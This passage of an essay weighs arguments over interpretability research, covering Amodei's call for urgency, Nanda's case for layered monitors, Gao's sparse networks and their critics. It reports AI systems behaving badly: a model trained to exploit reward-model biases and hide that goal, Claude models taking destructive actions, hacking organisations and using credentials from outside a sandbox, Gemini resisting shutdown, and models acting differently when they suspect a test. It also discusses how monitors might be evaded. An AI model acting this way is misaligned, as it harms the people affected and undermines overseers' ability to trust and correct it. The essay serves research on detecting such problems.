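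### The argument for urgency

Amodei starts from the fact that developers do not program a model's behaviour directly. They choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and the mechanisms emerge from these. So developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour by checking the design. He compares questioning the model to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

Amodei thinks opacity also keeps the debate about AI risk stuck. Nobody can observe a model thinking about seeking power, so the case for worrying about it relies on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find silly. He sympathises with both groups. Opacity also means that developers find jailbreaks only by chance, and that lenders can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

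Recent progress on features and circuits changed his mind about the prospects. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million figure overstates the count, because it includes dead latents. Even if each of the roughly 12 million live ones matched a real concept, they would be little more than 1% of a billion.

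Work on circuits shows how features combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. He also admits that knowing all the features and circuits would not by itself reduce risk, and that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

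Amodei uses a medical comparison to describe how he hopes to close the gap. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see whether it is working. Developers would likewise scan a model, change its training and scan it again. In a footnote, Amodei adds the condition that interpretability should work like a hidden exam. If developers trained a production model to produce clean scans, it might learn to do so while still having problems. Even if they don't train on the scans directly, developers who consult them too often while adjusting the training will gradually lose them as an independent check.

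Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before his own estimate for a working scanner. He therefore also asked governments for transparency rules and for controls on chip exports to China. He hoped the controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

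Amodei argues well that a working scanner would be valuable and that people should start building it early. His argument gives weaker support to the claim that this kind of research is the best way to find dangerous behaviour, because he doesn't compare sparse autoencoders or circuits with linear probes, or ask how much improved behavioural tests would find for the same effort.

### The appeal to researchers

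Amodei's first recommendation is for AI researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to work directly on interpretability. He calls this work arguably more important than the constant stream of model releases, and says it feels like "an ideal time to join the field" because the circuits results have opened many directions at once. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warns competitors that Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage.

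He also tells academics and independent researchers outside the big companies that they can do much of the work without huge amounts of computing power, and that it resembles basic science. Scientists from other fields would find rich data and young methods. He singles out neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network far more easily than from a brain. The passage ends by mentioning open jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team.

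In April 2025, a newcomer could still hear much the same invitation as in 2023, but it now came from the head of a leading AI company and included a deadline. The essay doesn't mention that sparse autoencoders had often performed worse than simpler methods. Amodei was also recruiting, so he stood to benefit from more people becoming interpretability researchers, though this doesn't make his advice wrong.

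### The hidden-objective experiment

The essay's best evidence that interpretability can find a problem is an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had published the month before. One group gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover what it was.

The objective concerned the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The planted goal was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how this worked, and repeated the three stages with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model:

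1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a fondness for needless decimal places or film recommendations.
2. They trained it to act on most of these biases but kept five out of this stage. A model that had merely picked up some habits should ignore those five, while one that had learned to chase high scores should exploit them too. In the replication, training increased exploitation of the five as well.
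3. They trained it to hide the objective under questioning. This fitted the story in the documents, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give terrible scores to answers that admit such flaws.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

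The result shows that investigators with enough access can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, and some relied on the search for suspicious documents that Google DeepMind later criticised. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the sparse autoencoder in the original experiment was trained on those documents. Auditors of a real model may not have a written description of its secret goal to train their tools on.

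The original model also revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples when an investigator asked it to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, instead of answering as the assistant. Twenty independent samples would therefore give about a 91% chance of at least one leak. An outsider who knew this method and could get the model to continue a text that way would probably have found a strong clue without any interpretability.

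The same trick almost never worked on the replicated model, and neither did automated questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 latents most active on the token marking the assistant's turn, they found one that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read about the biases. This is encouraging because the latent linked behaviours as different as recommending films and encouraging people to vote. But in the original Llama, the same latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

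The bigger limitation is that all four teams examined the same model, which had one planted problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that making the model was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project", and an auditor who knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which develops AI systems to do the auditing. They also raised the harder problem of how to tell whether an audit of a real model found every problem.

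### Nanda's reply

Nanda published a reply in a personal capacity in May 2025. He argued that current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then reread Amodei's essay, found that it doesn't explicitly say this, changed the framing and apologised. He also noted that he used to believe the stronger claim himself, and he had told The Inside View something close to it in 2023.

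Nanda mainly argues that people hold behavioural and internal evidence to different standards. They rightly say that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour, then assume that looking inside has no comparable weakness. But interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers against which to check their explanations. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the legible part of a model and not to the messy long tail, but he can't be sure. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

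Proving that a mechanism is absent is even harder than finding one. A team that finds a mechanism for deception can test it by switching it off. If the team finds nothing, the model may be honest, or the mechanism may be in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough, and nobody knows. He is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe.

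He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards that fail in different cases. Suppose a model takes 100 dangerous actions. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning catches 80, and a second monitor that reads its activations catches 60. If their failures are unrelated, the second monitor will catch about 12 of the 20 that the first one missed, leaving about 8. If the second monitor catches only actions that the first also catches, all 20 still get through. A fairly weak method based on the model's internals can be worth having if it catches actions that the other safeguards miss.

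A company could run low-compute probes on everything and use slower checks when a probe flags something. Researchers could use steering to make a test seem real to the model, as Anthropic did a few months later with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model does something bizarre, they can use interpretability to find possible explanations, then check them with other methods. Nanda also lists methods that don't use activations, including setting traps, editing a model's written reasoning, and questioning many copies separately to see whether their stories match.

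Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the exchange suggests. Tools that found 70% of the problems in current models could arguably meet Amodei's goal while falling far short of Nanda's 99.9% for a superintelligence. Amodei also says in a footnote that interpretability isn't the only way to reduce risk. They differ mainly in what they expect the tools to become. Amodei expects a scanner reliable enough to be a key part of deciding whether to release the most capable models, while Nanda expects a useful layer of defence, though he admits that he can't predict what a huge number of automated researchers might achieve.

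### Where the goal stood at the end of November 2026

Anthropic set a more modest target in February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company aimed to use interpretability by 1 October in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability, but only moderate confidence in those that did. One reason was that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time before its release.

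On 19 October Anthropic (2026) retired the goal that contained this target. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than planned. The public version of the roadmap, which leaves out some sensitive material, now has dated goals for security, misuse investigations, internal monitoring and policy, but none for interpretability. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

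The system cards show progress in everyday use. With Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic still described itself as experimenting with sparse autoencoder latents and two newer tools. Attribution graphs map which features influence which others, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. By June, such work was contributing to the main findings about Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic found internal evidence that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

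That finding is useful to developers because a model that knowingly crosses a line needs a different remedy from one that makes a mistake, and they could not easily distinguish the two from behaviour alone. But anyone could see the destructive actions without looking inside the model. Interpretability helped to explain a problem here, whereas the 2027 goal is to detect problems.

A serious problem that came to light in July is less favourable to the goal. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed what its models had done in 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents, and it kept the estimate at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in late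 September. If interpretability had been reliably detecting most problems, these disclosures should have caused less uncertainty.

Evaluation awareness is also still a difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The improvement may be entirely genuine, but developers would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Interpretability is well suited to finding this out. Anthropic treats it as one source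 of evidence alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It bases its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment, which uses interpretability. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card's honesty but argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant.

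This looks much closer to Nanda's several imperfect safeguards than to a scanner whose clean result would be conclusive. In its October update, Anthropic claims that interpretability is important and in regular use, a much weaker claim than that it reliably finds most problems. On the strict reading of "by 2027", the company had one month left to meet the goal.

Amodei has changed his mind about the race. In 2025, he doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists interpretability among his four priorities for the extra time and notes that current methods remain limited. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part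 2*, he still counted "how well we can look inside" a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if safety progress is unsatisfactory. The report also cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Capability progress had therefore sped up considerably since Amodei set the goal.

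### What would count as meeting it

Nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems an audit finds without knowing how many problems there are. Researchers can solve this by planting flaws themselves, provided they plant many different ones and keep the auditors from seeing documents that reveal them. The 2025 experiment had only one model. An audit that finds a planted flaw half the time would find five in a row about 3% of the time, so five successes out of five, on independently built models, would be decent evidence that the audit finds most flaws of that kind. Claiming that it finds them "reliably" should require more. An audit that finds 90% of flaws would find 29 in a row about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly that many successes without a failure to show that the true rate is higher than 90%.

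The tests would also have to include models without hidden objectives to check for false positives, since auditors who reported a hidden objective in every model would never miss one. To measure what interpretability adds, some teams should get the weights and others should not, but all should get the same data, time and behavioural tools. An audit in which interpretability made no difference could be excellent safety work, but it wouldn't meet a goal about what interpretability can detect.

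Planted flaws may still be easier to find than natural ones, so the most convincing evidence would be a record of predictions about real models. Before each release, Anthropic could write down what its internal methods had found and have outsiders keep the list. Comparing the list with problems that emerged later, from incidents or from reviews like the one in July, would show what the methods had missed. The record would still leave out problems that nobody ever noticed, including deception that was never discovered.

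## The case for still seeking full understanding

On 5 December 2025, four days after Google DeepMind's team announced its pivot, Leo Gao, who studies interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks people have given up on full reverse-engineering too early. The post gives his opinion, not OpenAI's. Nanda and Lindsey commented on drafts. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", so his case depends on how valuable it would be and whether anyone is getting closer to it.

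### What full understanding would be for

Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program with print statements. A programmer who prints one variable at a time learns a small fact from each run and can easily draw the wrong conclusion from these facts. A debugger shows much more of the program at once, and the programmer often discovers several mistaken assumptions together. Seeing more of a model's internals matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that appears to cooperate may be scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

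DeepMind's shutdown experiments on Gemini were print-statement debugging in this sense. They did not establish whether the model was confused or had reasoned its way to resisting shutdown, which someone who could read the model's algorithm could determine.

Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who understand why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, whereas a method found by trial and error may stop working without warning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models fairly closely. It adds that much of what interpretability researchers produce doesn't transfer well, so aiming for deep understanding doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge. But its own example of a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures is superposition,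 one of the field's most fundamental topics, which supports Gao's argument.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that developers who use pragmatic methods typically find a signal, such as a probe's score for deception, and then try to reduce it. The harder they try, the more they favour models that deceive without setting off the probe. Developers who understood the mechanism behind the deception could correct its cause, and might also be harder to fool. The commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind wants results sooner, so much of the disagreement is about how much time is left.

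Another commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about a model, nobody can hold that much detail. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because they must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make the answer wrong. If a good but fallible answer is enough, DeepMind wants that too, and it's unclear why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. But the same commenter likes most of the ambitious research agendas and thinks many of them are more likely to carry over to very different systems, so the objection applies more to the stated goal than to the research.

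### What Gao counts as progress

DeepMind had complained that nobody could say what a better reconstruction score for a sparse autoencoder would make possible. Gao describes two measures for ambitious work that he thinks are better.

Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by writing down when the feature should be active, predicting its activations from that description alone, and substituting the predictions for the real values. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters for the model's performance. Another method, causal scrubbing, tests explanations of circuits. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

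According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone has devised. He finds this encouraging, since it leaves researchers plenty of room to improve by passing weaker tests first and then stricter ones. It also shows how far away full understanding is. He admits that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one looks no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit that passed an easier one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

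DeepMind's complaint still partly applies, because a partial score on Gao's measures doesn't translate into a safety benefit either. Gao answers that knowledge accumulates, so studying a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao mainly has in mind his own team's progress. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has very many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero.

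The researchers trained these models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also mildly restricted activations, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which encourages the model to keep each concept in one place.

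The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. The search decides for every node (a neuron, say, or an attention channel) whether to keep it. If $x_i$ is the node's activation, $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training data, and $m_i$ is 1 for a kept node and 0 for a deleted one, the search amounts to

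$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \text{minimise } L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the task and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour small circuits. A deleted node keeps its usual average value but carries no information about the particular input. The target was normally a loss of 0.15. If every example were equally hard, this would mean giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

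Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. They were both sufficient and necessary for the task, since performance collapsed when the team deleted the circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron activates on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model does the task.

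Their account of nested lists is more interesting because it predicted a mistake. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, then closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough and one if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens with one open bracket averages 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets averages only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

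The full sparse model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. The team could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a code comment before the list. This is the best evidence in the paper, because an explanation merely fitted to a few examples would be unlikely to predict a new failure that also occurs in dense models. It would also satisfy DeepMind's pragmatic team, which accepts a successful prediction about an intervention as a proxy task.

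The explanations are less tidy than the diagrams suggest. The team interpreted circuits for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might find the circuit without knowing the task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They think that circuit would be hard to trace without data designed for the task.

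### The cost, and what has followed

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it more interpretable but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more interpretable and more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say that their method can't be used to understand a frontier model completely, and that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

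The team proposes linking sparse models to ordinary dense ones with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. They train the sparse model alongside an existing dense model. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations, so the older method is still used, but in a different role. When the team changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. These experiments show that a bridge can carry a concept across, but not that the dense model computes with it in the same way as the sparse model.

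Gao uses the results to argue that the field is moving quickly. In 2022, researchers found a circuit for a simple language task that involved more than two dozen attention heads. With 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the account still left out much of the network. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed, while his team built one that was easier to explain. I put more weight on this difference than he does, since existing models are the ones people need to check.

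Other researchers have since looked outside the hand-picked circuits. Gao had admitted that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of his team's models and in two models trained on simple stories, with a dense model, Pythia-70m, as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. So sparse models seem to be interpretable beyond a few good examples. However, a weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining individual weights would still not fully explain the model.

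Parameter decomposition starts from a finished model, which avoids the cost of sparse training. It splits the model's weights into a sum of simple components and aims for only a few of them to matter for any given input. Gao considers it a promising alternative, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues a related idea. Gao also counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious work that gives up some rigour to handle frontier models.

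*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with DeepMind that researchers need to test their work against real behaviour and data, but finds both visions incomplete.

### Discovery without a plan

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected impact. He thinks that important scientific work often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that it's almost impossible to predict how the biggest breakthroughs will matter. He asked readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin, before having their theories, had tried to predict how those theories would change the world and had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

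Ngo also feared that new researchers would abandon the ideal of a fundamental science of intelligence before learning what it was. Many older researchers who had hoped for such a science have given up, but they at least know what they gave up on. He later clarified that this part of his comment was mainly about evaluations, forecasting and policy work. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those, but still called it a step in the same direction. He named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed to him robustly good.

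Two academics made related arguments. At a workshop that month, someone asked the interpretability researcher David Bau about Nanda's post. Bau (2025) writes in *In Defense of Curiosity* that he answered with the history of glassmaking in Venice, whose 17th-century transformation reminded him of the field's present situation. Christopher Potts of Stanford had pointed out in August 2025, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

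All these examples are successes, because those are what we remember. Many people as curious as Newton found nothing, and plenty of research that people mocked as a dead end really was one. The examples show that a breakthrough can happen without a plan, but not that an individual researcher has better odds working without one.

Rohin Shah, whose views had influenced the DeepMind team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought that monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that the problem was solved. Ngo sees knowing beforehand as a large part of the goal. He considers engineering without that knowledge to be relying on luck, and said such engineering could also do harm.

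Shah answered that any action could do harm, and that such work as a whole substantially reduces the expected risk. He also found a tension in Ngo's position. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. If the outcome could go either way, many ordinary improvements should be able to shift it, so it would be odd for engineering to be nearly useless. I think Shah is right. His argument supports doing incremental work, but it doesn't settle how many people should do something else.

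Another participant objected that curiosity also drove AI progress, and so helped create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aim on hold when it began scaling up deep learning. He admitted that it's easy to make history fit a theory in this way.

Google DeepMind had anticipated the general objection by claiming that the field already does too much curiosity-driven work. The team based this claim on its impression of the field, not a count, and Ngo has no count either. DeepMind adds that persevering with a great idea is easy compared with recognising one. Its time limits need not mean abandoning a hard problem, since researchers can try one approach for two weeks and then another. Slow work deserves longer, including developing new architectures and presumably sparse training.

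### The charge that pragmatic work is a trap

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), accepts that both understanding and practical results matter but doubts that one project can pursue both. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about how a model works and one for how much they improve a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. He thinks the second will take over in practice, because "the metric moved" is easier to see than "we learned something".

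Interpretability researchers would be at a disadvantage if their projects were judged only by whether they outperformed other methods. They have the extra work of studying a model's internals, but would have to beat methods that skip this work. Projects would continue if they did better than a good prompt and end if they didn't, however much they taught people.

yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic uses to translate Claude's activations into readable text. According to the limitations he quotes from Anthropic's paper, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the translating model may describe structure that isn't there. He concludes that the method gives no real understanding and might also mislead anyone using it to monitor a model. He makes similar criticisms of activation oracles.

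The warning is reasonable, but the example doesn't show anyone falling into the trap. The method comes from Anthropic, not from a team following DeepMind's rules, and yogesh doesn't identify a valuable project that ended because it did worse than a baseline. DeepMind's rules also allow projects that aim at understanding, as long as the researchers test a prediction. The bracket circuit would meet that requirement even though it has no practical use. The danger is greater for work that takes years to produce its first good prediction.

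### Goodfire's optimism

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, makes the most hopeful case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. The essay starts from researchers' complete access to a model's weights and activations, an advantage over neuroscience that Anthropic had already claimed. Biologists have made great progress without such access. The essay also points to structure already found in models. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a genomics model, and others found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

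Goodfire also expects methods that need no labels to improve with more computation, as such methods have elsewhere in machine learning. It hopes AI agents will take over much of the tedious analysis. It guesses fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full-time, so it sees little reason to give up yet.

Complete access is an advantage, but researchers had it throughout the years when sparse autoencoders disappointed them. They can read every number in a model and still not know what the numbers mean. The comparison with biology also supports the pragmatists, because doctors cure many diseases without coming close to fully understanding the body. Goodfire itself says success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will be able to explain.

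Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *intentional design* describes technology the company is developing to steer how models learn, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses Goodfire's recent funding. Goodfire's optimism essay calls for far more investment and talent, and in October 2025 the company announced a fellowship for interpretability research. Newcomers therefore have reason to read the essay partly as recruitment, as they do with Amodei's. They can easily check the arguments about access and structure independently, but not the forecast that the tools will arrive in time.

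### What would count against the aim

When a linear probe beats a sparse autoencoder at detecting a known concept, that is evidence against using sparse autoencoders for that task, but only weak evidence that people can't understand networks. Sparse autoencoders are one way to break up activations, and there are other approaches to understanding networks. Gao's team changes how the model is built, and parameter decomposition works on the weights.

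The failure of sparse autoencoders should still lower confidence in the aim somewhat. They were the leading candidate for two years, and people had very similar hopes for them. If supporters could answer every disappointment by naming the next method, no result would count against the aim.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the promise of ambitious interpretability as a whole. Researchers could test for this by comparing the size of a circuit with the length of the shortest explanation that predicts its behaviour on new inputs. If a page of text predicts what 50,000 connections will do, researchers have understood something about the circuit. If several teams with good AI assistance keep finding that no explanation much shorter than the list of connections works, they have copied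 the mechanism without explaining it.

Trouble with scaling is harder to interpret because the difficulty beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights might come from the models themselves or from faults in the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The difficulty would matter more if it persisted after researchers fixed those faults. Gao would also have less reason to hope that knowledge can be carried over to other systems if explanations from sparse models regularly led to wrong predictions about the dense models they were bridged to, even if the sparse models became perfectly clear.

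Testing whether full understanding is possible takes the least compute on very small models. AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. If researchers still couldn't explain models of that size after several years of serious effort, they could hardly blame a lack of computing power.

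## The case that too many newcomers were sent to interpretability

Some people thought interpretability was attracting too many beginners even before sparse autoencoders became famous. The blog post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* came out in the summer of 2023, before the first of Anthropic's Monosemanticity papers. Its author taught AI safety to students and admitted to steering too many of them towards interpretability.

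Critics often treat three charges as one: that the research has low value, that too many people have gone into it, and that it teaches beginners bad habits. Each charge needs different evidence. Valuable research can still attract too many people, and a crowded field can be a good place to learn how to run experiments.

### Doubts about the value of the research

The 2023 post mostly replies to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce AI risk. It argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, the author would expect it to have done so through ordinary prompting.

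There might also be no deceptive thought to find. The post quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for a jungle. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, yet still do it when the opportunity comes. Hubinger had listed eight levels of interpretability, and only levels 7 and 8 offer any defence against deception. The author thought the field had reached level 2.

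The author was most confident in criticising "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. The dangerous properties are broad abilities such as situational awareness, which a model builds from harmless pieces like the date, its location and what its users need. Removing those pieces would make the model less useful.

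This objection has held up well. A year later, Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own deception latent. The objection is weaker against research that tests how a direction affects behaviour, as Anthropic did with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That audit is also the best counterexample to the claim that people could do better without interpretability, because nobody could trust the model's behaviour in tests. But Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading the model's written reasoning, which is the kind of monitoring the author had recommended.

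### The argument from complexity

A month after Amodei's appeal for more researchers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gave a more general reason for doubt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce patterns that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Models also keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so studying a single component may reveal little.

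*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. This doesn't help developers much if a mistake in that environment would be catastrophic, or if the model can tell when it is being tested.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model into an explanation a person can grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been much simpler.

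Few ambitious researchers need an explanation that short. Another sceptic of the field has estimated that a very good account of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages, which a team could consult without anyone remembering all of it. That standard is more sensible, but it's still hard to see how people would search that many pages for a hidden plan without relying on AI.

Their point about exceptions is stronger. A short explanation keeps the general patterns and drops the odd cases, but a system is often most dangerous in how it responds to those cases. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's willingness to leave a model's messy long tail unexplained.

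The essay then goes through a decade of disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers thought they had found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but it vanished on a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders are the latest example. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

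These failures are real, but the list is only a rough guide to whether reverse-engineering can succeed. Saliency maps, for instance, were never meant to show how a network computes anything. The newsletter edition of the essay also opens by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. The edition on the magazine's own site, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), correctly says that DeepMind had deprioritised sparse autoencoders, and its team stayed in the field. The sceptic who opens *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, concluded more carefully from similar evidence that current work was far from useful, but that it's hard to be very confident a new field won't succeed.

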